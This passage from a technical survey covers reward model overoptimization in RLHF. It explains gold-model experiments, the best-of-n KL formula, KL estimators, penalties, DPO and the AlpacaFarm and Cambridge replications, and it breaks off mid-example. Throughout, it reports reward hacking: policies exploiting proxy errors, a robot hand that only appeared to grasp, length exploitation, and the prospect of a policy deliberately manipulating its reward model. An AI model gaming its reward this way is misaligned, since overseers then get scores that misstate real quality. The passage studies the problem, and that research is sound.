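This is surprising and somewhat reassuring, but it rests on two policies that differ in size by a factor of five. The researchers say that a closer look might reveal trends they missed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) has since tested a wider range of policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues offer one tentative explanation for their result, which is that reinforcement learning may mostly reweight responses the initial policy could already write. A larger policy would then model the human demonstrations better without adding optimization pressure.

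### A single question at increasing n

All these curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much messier. The paper includes one best-of-n example, which uses the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and the 12-million-parameter proxy. The prompt is an old riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer is a sponge.

| n | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
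|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water into its cavity | 0.95 | 0.55 |

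The proxy score never falls, because a new response replaces the old one only if it has a higher proxy score. The gold score rises until the policy produces the right answer at n = 10, drops as responses about stirring and tornadoes get higher proxy scores, and then recovers. The proxy–gold gap is −0.25 for the sponge, 1.23 for the tornado and 0.40 for the pothole. This prompt alone does not reveal the shape of the average curve.

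Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. The gold scores have a variance of 1, so if the selected responses' scores vary about as much as those of ordinary responses, the standard error of the average is 0.05 with 400 prompts and 0.01 with 10,000.

A falling average gold score shows that the responses got worse by the gold model's standard, but someone has to read them to find out how. When Stiennon and colleagues read their overoptimized summaries, they could see the odd phrasing that the reward model had learned to score highly. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether the responses in the gold-model experiment showed any trends under heavy optimization. Gao and colleagues pointed to the example in the paper and said they had not done much qualitative analysis.

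### Correct by definition, fallible outside the experiment

The last line of the table also shows that the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, 0.55 to 0.48, although the sponge is the correct answer and most people would surely prefer it. Best-of-30,000 therefore found the best response in the table as the experiment measures it, but passed over the correct answer because the proxy and gold models both scored the pothole higher.

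The experiment defines quality as whatever the gold model rewards, so the gold model cannot be wrong, and any departure from its scores is an error. This definition makes the measurements exact. Similarly, a physicist who tests a tracking method on a simulated planet knows the planet's true position within the simulation perfectly, whether or not the simulated orbit matches a real one.

Outside the experiment, the gold model is an ordinary learned reward model with the usual faults. In the InstructGPT project, it served as the proxy. Ouyang and colleagues optimized their policies against it with PPO and added a KL penalty to mitigate overoptimization. They would not have needed this penalty if the model's scores had been the true reward. Most of its training comparisons came from policies trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so relatively few of them included heavily optimized responses.

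The labels also had problems. Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they collected the labels. They reversed this order for the final evaluation of the policies, because truthfulness and harmlessness were the qualities they really cared about. They also point out that the labellers had not written the prompts and could misjudge what a user wanted. The gold model therefore imperfectly predicts what about 40 contractors chose under the original instructions.

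Newer gold models have the same weakness. Raychev and colleagues trained one with 32 billion parameters that agrees 79% of the time with held-out preferences inferred from Reddit votes. They caution that such agreement does not show that a model scores optimized responses reliably.

Two separate mismatches are thus at work. Suppose that a number $u$ could express how good a response really is for the people concerned, on the same scale as the two models' scores. Averaged over an optimized policy's responses, the proxy's total error splits into two parts:

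$$\bar r_{\text{proxy}} - \bar u = \big(\bar r_{\text{proxy}} - \bar r_{\text{gold}}\big) + \big(\bar r_{\text{gold}} - \bar u\big)$$

The experiment measures the first bracket, the proxy–gold mismatch, but cannot measure the second, the gold–human mismatch. The proxy learns the gold model's preferences, including its mistakes, so a policy optimized against the proxy will tend to exploit some of those mistakes too. Both models will then give high scores to responses that people would not like. The omission would do little harm if the gold model's errors were unrelated to what the optimization selects for, because the gold–human mismatch would then stay near its starting value.

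For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn in the 2023 version of the paper, though not in the original, that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would show no gap, however wrong both models' scores were. Some of the improvement with proxy size may therefore come from copying the gold model more closely, which need not bring an equal improvement in human terms.

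In the LessWrong discussion, Gao and colleagues divide the problem more finely, into three gaps. A reward model is less valid on responses unlike its training data, it does not capture even the training data perfectly, and the data do not perfectly express what people intend. Gold-model experiments reproduce only the first two gaps. They say the third plausibly contains most of the difficulty of outer alignment, which is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. Their standard example is a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The labels were mistaken, so even a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have rewarded the trick.

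The results may also not carry over to human labels. The proxies and the gold model share an architecture and a family of pretrained models, so their scores may be correlated in ways that a reward model's scores and a person's judgments are not. It may therefore be easier to train a proxy to match another reward model than to match people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they ran no experiment with human judges to measure its effect. The rise and fall of the gold score matches what Stiennon and colleagues had found with people, but the particular values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have no similar support from human data.

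The evidence also comes mainly from one kind of task, although the researchers mention seeing visually similar curves for a policy that answers questions by browsing the web. The policies were weak by later standards, and the researchers judged that none could deliberately manipulate its reward model. A policy that could do so might break the smooth trends altogether, so they advise caution in extrapolating the curves.

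## KL divergence as the measure of how far a policy has been optimized

A curve of gold scores needs a horizontal axis that shows how much the policy has been optimized. This is usually the KL divergence from the initial policy, which is defined for any method that produces a new distribution over responses. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law gives the example of drawing responses from the initial policy until one falls in a chosen set, then keeping that one. The KL divergence here is minus the logarithm of the chance that a single response falls in the set, so it measures how selective the optimization has been. It is 6.9 nats if the chance is one in a thousand and 13.8 nats if the chance is one in a million.

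Many experimenters plot the square root of the divergence, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) uses pairs of normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The divergence is 0.005 nats when their means are 0.1 apart and 0.5 nats when they are 1 apart. Ten times the shift gives a hundred times the divergence, so the square root of the divergence is proportional to the shift.

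Aouad and colleagues give another reason. Suppose the rewards of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the KL divergence of a new policy and $\Delta$ its gain in average reward. A standard inequality from information theory then gives, for every positive number $t$,

$$t\,\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

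The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it becomes $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With $\sigma = 1$, a policy can gain at most 2 points at 2 nats and 4 points at 8 nats. Plotted against $\sqrt{K}$, this bound is a straight line, which makes it easy to see where a gold curve stops rising steadily.

### The best-of-n formula

For best-of-n, the experimenter can calculate the divergence without measuring anything. Each response has a quantile $u$, the share of the initial policy's responses to the same prompt that have a lower proxy score. If ties are negligible, the quantile of a random response from the initial policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with density 1.

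Best-of-n keeps the highest of n such draws. The highest is below $u$ only if all n are, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's quantile has density $nu^{n-1}$. The selection depends only on the scores, so best-of-n makes a response at quantile $u$ exactly $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as it was before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

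The last step holds because the remaining integral equals $-1/n$. The term $\log n$ is the KL divergence from picking at random among the top $1/n$ of responses. The true KL divergence is almost one nat lower when $n$ is large, because the selected response falls outside the top $1/n$ about 37% of the time.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
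| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

These KL values are the same for every prompt, policy and proxy, so the horizontal positions of a best-of-n curve contain no sampling noise. However, each further nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the OpenAI experiment with openly available models and stopped at n = 12,500. Generating and scoring that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. One more nat would have taken about 34,000 responses per prompt and 1,900 GPU hours, and reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion responses per prompt.

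### When the formula overstates the divergence

For years researchers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two possible responses, each with probability one half, of which the reward model prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the first only if all n draws produce it. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the second response, so its divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. At n = 10 the true divergence is within 0.01 of this limit, whereas the formula gives 1.40, and its value keeps growing with n.

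The derivation above fails here because the quantiles are not uniform. Once the best response has turned up, further draws only repeat earlier responses. The formula is exact for a continuous distribution, in which no single response has positive probability, and OpenAI's post states that condition. A language model never meets it exactly but can come very close. If no response to a prompt has a probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats at n = 1,000 with this bound requires $\delta$ to be below about 5 in 100 million.

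Long answers usually meet that requirement easily. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Short answers may fail to meet it. If the proxy's highest-scoring answer to a question has a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence for that question cannot exceed 6.9 nats, but the formula gives 10.0 nats at n = 60,000.

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate that adapts to each case. It needs only $\varepsilon$, the initial policy's probability of the selected response. With $m = (1-\varepsilon)^n$, the chance that n draws would all miss that response, the estimate is

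$$\hat D = m\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\Big) + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{\varepsilon}$$

For a very improbable response, $m$ is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the usual formula. For a response that n draws would almost certainly include, $m$ is close to 0 and the estimate becomes $-\log\varepsilon$. The researchers conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests are consistent with this.

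More recent theoretical work, such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), states the formula as a bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures, including the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, where the bound is $n - 1 - \log n$. At n = 1,000, the swapped bound is 992 nats and the usual one is 5.9, so a KL figure is hard to interpret unless its direction is clear.

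When the formula overestimates KL in a gold-model experiment, it shifts the best-of-n points to the right. Best-of-n then appears to need more KL than it does, so correcting the error could only increase its advantage over reinforcement learning at equal KL.

### Estimating KL in reinforcement learning

The KL divergence between a policy trained with PPO and its initial policy has no closed-form formula, so experimenters estimate it from sampled responses. For each token in a response, they subtract the log-probability under the initial policy from the log-probability under the trained policy. The sum of these differences is the response's log ratio, and the average log ratio across responses is the estimate.

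The true divergence is never negative, but a single log ratio is negative whenever the optimized policy writes a response that optimization has made less likely. In the earlier example, the initial policy writes each of two responses half the time, and the optimized policy writes the first 90% of the time. The log ratio is 0.59 for the first response and −1.61 for the second, and the true divergence is 0.37. About 7% of samples of ten responses will contain the second response three or more times, which makes the estimated divergence negative.

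Schulman compares this plain estimator, $k_1$, with two alternatives. All three are functions of $\rho = \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$:

| Estimator | First response | Second response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 = -\log\rho$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| $k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| $k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Neither $k_2$ nor $k_3$ can be negative. In Schulman's test with normal distributions and a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, while those of $k_2$ and $k_3$ were 1.4 times. But $k_2$ is biased, and the bias grows with the divergence, from 0.2% of the true value in that test to 25% when the true divergence was 0.5. $k_3$ is unbiased, but a single response can dominate the average if the optimized policy has made it extremely unlikely, because its $\rho$ is then very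 large. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found that the variance of $k_3$ can be unbounded.

The choice of estimator can considerably change the KL values on a plot's axis. Coste and colleagues used $k_2$ for PPO, and their PPO curves run to 150, whereas their best-of-n curves end at 8.4 nats. If they applied $k_2$ to whole responses, as their formula indicates, the squared log ratio averages 300 at a value of 150, so the true divergence, which is the average log ratio, is at most the square root of 300, or about 17 nats. They caution that the PPO and best-of-n scales differ, partly because of how they calculated the divergence.

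Amini and colleagues propose a more stable method, which calculates the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response. This is possible because the model has already computed a probability for every possible next token. Adding these values along the response gives an estimate that is right on average, never negative, and at most as variable as $k_1$. The responses are still sampled at random, but each value no longer depends on which token was sampled at that position. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, this method gave the steadiest estimates of those they tested. Using it in the training penalty also made training runs more consistent.

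Response length also affects KL divergence, because a response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens. If two policies differ by 0.05 nats per token on average, their divergence is 10 nats for 200-token responses and 20 nats for 400-token responses. A policy that learns to write longer answers therefore accumulates KL even if its per-token divergence does not increase. This is a practical concern because Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers where people would prefer a short one. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove the effect, but the result would not be comparable with the best-of-n formula, which applies to whole responses.

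The KL curve is useful to developers even when the estimates are rough. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* advises watching it during training, since a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Large distances without reward, and the reverse

Even a perfect estimate of KL would not show how much of a policy's change was related to reward. Gao and colleagues note that some changes increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

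Suppose each answer contains 20 independent choices of wording, such as "big" or "large", that don't affect either reward model's score, and the initial policy picks each option with equal probability. A policy that always picks the first option has a KL divergence from the initial policy of $\log 2$ nats per choice, or 13.9 nats in total. This is more than best-of-60,000 sampling produces, but both scores are unchanged.

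Suppose the initial policy is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question. Raising the probability of "yes" to 99% produces a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, about the same as the formula gives for best-of-4. If the gold model gives "yes" a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of −1, the average gold score rises from 0 to 0.98. This second policy's KL divergence is less than a twentieth of the first's, but nearly half of its answers have changed from "no" to "yes".

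In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a measured example of a large KL divergence that brings little reward. They searched for token strings that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored highly. The highest-scoring string they found was so unnatural that its log-probability under the chat model Llama 2 was about −1,340. A policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2 has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2, but its average reward is less than 0.03 higher.

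They also prove that the opposite can happen if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely high values are not rare enough. Suppose the initial policy writes one kind of response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000. A policy that writes it once in a hundred times is only 0.08 nats from the initial policy, but its average reward is 10 points higher. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the ceiling of Aouad and colleagues would allow a gain of only 0.4 at that distance. Kwa and colleagues show that with a truly heavy-tailed reward, for any average reward and any KL above zero, some policy achieves that reward at that KL with no improvement in quality.

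Their tests give little sign that current reward models behave this way. Starling's scores for 16,000 Llama responses looked approximately normal, and its scores for random token strings were also mostly consistent with a light tail. However, a policy can easily reach a reward model's mistakes even when they are not extreme. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a small model in which every quantity can be computed exactly. When the proxy overrated rare outputs, optimization first improved the true reward and later reduced it. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the initial improvement did not occur. Even optimizing within a tightly limited family of policies, which stands in for prompting, cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while raising the proxy reward to 0.87. A KL limit offers little protection against this kind of error, because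 making a common response more common adds little KL divergence.

### Comparing methods at equal KL

These examples help explain why, in the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose and then fell over a much wider range of KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step changes the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence probably comes from changes like choosing "big" over "large", since each update alters parameters that the model uses for every prompt.

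Best-of-n is also an unusually strong competitor to PPO on this measure. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which it matched or beat more elaborate methods at equal KL. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses their bound to relate best-of-n, for very long responses, to the best possible policy under a KL penalty. But efficiency in KL doesn't imply efficiency in computing time. According to OpenAI's post, best-of-n gets more out of each nat at small KL distances, while reinforcement learning needs less computation at large ones.

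Best-of-n sampling and PPO look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score than when it is plotted against KL. PPO starts with a larger proxy–gold gap, so it needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clean trends for any one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

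Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used KL divergence as a common scale for comparing online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In online training, the current policy keeps writing new responses for a proxy to judge, while offline training uses a fixed set of labelled pairs. The researchers used the same loss function for both and had a "golden" preference model judge the results on four datasets. Both kinds of training overoptimized, and online training generally gave better results at equal KL.

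Gao and colleagues' objection applies to that comparison, since offline training may increase KL more through changes that do not matter. Tang and colleagues also found that online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and the objection does not affect this finding because the height of a peak does not depend on the horizontal axis. The tuning also favoured offline training, because the researchers pooled offline results from many settings but used one fixed group of settings online. The difference in peaks was small on two of the datasets.

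Equal-KL comparisons are more convincing when two methods work in similar ways. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a related online algorithm at many strengths of the KL penalty. The two methods achieved nearly the same reward at a given KL on two datasets, and the remaining differences looked like noise.

The proxy score is the most natural alternative to KL divergence for the horizontal axis, since the policy is trained to increase it, but it depends on the proxy. A proxy with large exploitable errors produces high scores, which stretches the axis where overoptimization is worst, and a score of 1.5 from one proxy need not represent the same amount of optimization as 1.5 from another. The number of training steps is easy to record, but its meaning changes with the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the policy. Under a strong KL penalty, the policy can also stop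 changing while the step count continues to rise. The number of samples, n, is exact but applies only to best-of-n, where it carries the same information as the KL formula.

KL is the best of these measures for a single method with fixed settings. The peak gold score is a safer basis for comparing different methods, and a plot of gold against proxy score shows how each method reached its peak.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

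Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents overoptimization by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy of the same size, using penalties of different strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, where its gold score matched that of an unpenalized policy at the same distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

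At a given KL, policies trained using PPO with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but their gold scores were not measurably better. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, the other experiments did not use one.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that experimenters choose before training. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the initial policy. The researchers say they do not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

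A KL penalty can be useful alongside another safeguard even if it achieves little on its own. When Coste and colleagues trained policies against a single reward model with 25% of its training labels deliberately wrong, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and a penalty that large significantly lowered the final gold score. When they instead used a cautious combination of five reward models' scores, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not notably lower the gold score. Without any penalty, the combined score still allowed some overoptimization under PPO.

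*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports gold-model experiments in four settings, with penalty coefficients from 0.005 to 0.1. In two of the settings, the researchers tried six values, including zero, and chose a non-zero one both times. This is consistent with the early-stopping result, because a penalty that merely holds the policy back will improve the final score if the training run has a fixed length and would otherwise overshoot the peak. Given the twentyfold range, a coefficient from one experiment is a poor guide to the next, partly because the penalty is weighed against a reward whose scale is arbitrary.

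Kwa and colleagues show that, in theory, gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality indefinitely if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. In real experiments gold scores fall instead, so at least one of these conditions must not hold. Independence is the most likely to fail, because a reward model's errors tend to depend on the kind of response, and Kwa and colleagues also think that real reward models violate it.

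### KL budgets without a reward model

Some training methods have no proxy score to plot. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the ideal policy under a KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward. The loss for a labelled pair becomes

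$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy is in effect its own reward model. A smaller $\beta$ lets it move further from the initial policy, so $\beta$ sets an approximate KL budget.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used such budgets to look for overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log ratios. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method. They then measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries better than those in the dataset. This is not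 quite a gold-model experiment, because GPT-4 did not supply the training labels, so a falling win rate could partly reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and those of the human labellers.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. With the larger budgets, it often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data, and further training increased the KL while making the summaries worse. IPO generally reached a lower KL at the same $\beta$ and overoptimized less.

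Model size mattered much more with DPO than in the 2022 experiment, where the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for two policies of different sizes. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter DPO model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost at once. This is probably because Gao and colleagues could enlarge the policy while keeping the proxy reward model fixed, whereas in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so both grow together.

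Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning formula to their results, using the win rate in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as the square root of KL increases, but they are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

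They also checked how closely the log ratio of a response tracked its length. The relationship was stronger in small models and, at every model size, under small KL budgets. They hypothesize that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest feature of the data. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimization. So even when a small KL budget limits how much a policy changes, most of that change can still go into a crude feature such as length.

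The researchers trace part of the problem to the loss itself, which constrains only the responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the initial policy gives with equal probability. The data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives these two equal probability, even if nearly all the probability has moved to the third response, which has no labels. The policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is then almost 1.1 nats, but the loss has not changed. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) likewise suggests that offline methods use their KL budgets inefficiently because they regularize the policy only on old responses, not on the ones it now writes.

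## Open replications from 2023: AlpacaFarm and the Cambridge ensemble study

Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the 2022 experiment, because its policies, proxies and gold model were all closed. By October 2023, the materials for an independent replication were available. The Pythia suite supplied open language models in many sizes, some with only 14 million parameters. A Stanford project supplied a public set of instructions and a gold reward model trained on enough human preferences to stand in for people.

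### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator for research on human feedback so that researchers could develop training methods on cheap simulated preferences and then retrain the best ones on human preferences. They started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They divided 42,000 of these into sets for different purposes and kept the other 10,000 in reserve.

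| Split | Instructions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 | Training the initial policy on example answers |
| Preference | 10,000 | Collecting labels on pairs of responses |
| Unlabelled | 20,000 | Prompts for PPO and similar methods |
| Validation | 2,000 | Development and tuning |

The labels came from 13 simulated annotators, each a different prompt to one of OpenAI's models. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used text-davinci-003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts included an instruction to favour long or short answers. The models tended to choose whichever response came first, so the researchers randomized the order. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human annotator did (66%).

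Crowdworkers cost $300 per 1,000 comparisons, while the simulated pool cost $12. The researchers wanted some of the training labels to be wrong, so they replaced a random half of them with coin tosses. About half of the tosses were wrong, which made about 25% of all training labels wrong. Since the team paid OpenAI only for the labels it didn't replace, training labels cost $6 per 1,000.

Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and optimized a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy against it. They measured quality as a win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which annotators preferred the policy's answer to one from text-davinci-003. The win rate rose and then fell as optimization increased. The same happened when people supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, so the simulator reproduced a pattern that occurs with human feedback.

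Overoptimization did not appear when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied consistent labels. Win rates kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With human feedback, PPO won 55% of comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 51%, so a researcher relying on the consistent annotator would have picked the wrong method. Label errors mattered more than the variety of annotators. Of the error rates the team tried, 25% was the lowest that produced overoptimization.

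Performance began to decline early in optimization. Best-of-n sampling performed best at around n = 16, a KL divergence of less than 2 nats from the initial policy, and PPO usually peaked very early in a run of 390 steps.

Unlike the 2022 experiment, AlpacaFarm checks its simulation directly against human feedback. The researchers ranked a set of models and training methods once entirely in simulation and once with human feedback. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the existing models that the researchers had not trained. The settings transferred less well than the rankings, since the researchers settled on a KL penalty coefficient for PPO of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones.

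The policies did not transfer well either. People preferred the PPO policy trained on the error-filled simulated labels to text-davinci-003 only 43% of the time, no more often than they preferred the initial policy (44%). Training on the consistent GPT-4 labels raised this to 50%. The error-filled labels, which reproduced overoptimization better, were therefore worse for training a model that people would use.

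### A public gold model

Later researchers mostly adopted a different part of the project, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the human labels. The Stanford group uploaded the public copy, tatsu-lab's *alpaca-farm-reward-model-human-wdiff*, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 24 May 2023. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes it as a LLaMA model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm's human preference data.

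Those data came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 of them a 25-question test, kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers, and spent $3,000 on labelling the preference split. In many of the open experiments, the gold reward model was therefore trained on about 10,000 judgments by at most 16 people. The workers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses containing lists 69% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices has probably learned the same preferences.

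A reward model is much cheaper to use than the simulated annotators. At AlpacaFarm's rates, the 240,000 comparisons in the hypothetical study described earlier would cost $72,000 with crowdworkers and $2,880 with the simulated pool. A gold model of about this size would score the same responses for around $16. Researchers can also keep a copy of it, whereas annotators that run on OpenAI's servers are available only while the company offers the same models.

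### The Cambridge experiment

In October 2023, Coste and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and University College London, used this gold model to rebuild the OpenAI experiment. They also published their code, which gave other teams a working version to start from.

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxies came from Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Replacing the final layer with the much smaller one used in a reward model cut these counts to 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The final layer makes up a large share of a small language model, so the smaller models lost a greater proportion of their parameters. Both the policy and the proxies first went through supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm's 10,000 demonstrations.

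The fine-tuned policy then generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model scored both. AlpacaFarm sets aside only 10,000 instructions for preference labels, but a gold model can label any prompt at almost no cost. The researchers made two versions of the dataset, one in which every label matched the gold model's scores and one with 25% of the labels reversed. They trained each proxy for five passes over the data. The proxies predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out labels correctly.

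The Cambridge study optimized with best-of-n, using n up to 12,500, and with PPO for 3,000 steps. Best-of-n took 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. That would cost $1,400 at the $2 per GPU hour assumed earlier, so a university group could afford the experiment.

Coste and colleagues reproduced three sets of curves from 2022:

- best-of-n gold scores for proxies of different sizes, all trained on 46,000 prompts;
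- best-of-n gold scores for the 44-million-parameter proxy with different amounts of training data;
- PPO gold scores for the same proxy with different amounts of training data.

In each set the trends resembled the originals, with larger proxies and more data giving better results. The researchers describe this as a qualitative reproduction. They did not test the two fitted formulas, the claim that the coefficients change smoothly with proxy size, or the claim that a larger policy does not overoptimize sooner. Their best-of-n curves also stop at 8.4 nats, short of the 10 nats at which Gao and colleagues checked their forecast.

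The best-of-n reproduction also used the dataset with 25% wrong labels, because overoptimization was hard to see without label errors at the values of n the team had the resources to test. Gao and colleagues had seen gold scores fall even with error-free labels. The open experiment therefore confirms, with different models and data, that a gold score can rise and then fall, but not how soon the fall begins.

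### Three ways to combine reward models

The Cambridge study mainly tested whether combining the rewards of several proxies reduces overoptimization. A proxy's mistakes depend partly on chance, such as the starting values of its new final layer and the order of its training data. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in these respects and combined their rewards. If one proxy overrates a strange response, the other four may not.

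Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the rewards that $k$ proxies give response $y$ to prompt $x$. The researchers compared three combinations:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y)$$

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x,y) = \min_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

$$R_{\text{var}}(x,y) = R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)\big)^2$$

The last formula, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts the variance of the five rewards multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, so a response loses reward when the proxies disagree about it. Both this formula and the worst case give more conservative estimates than the mean, which a single very high reward can pull up.

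Suppose best-of-n has to choose between two responses. All numbers are invented, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

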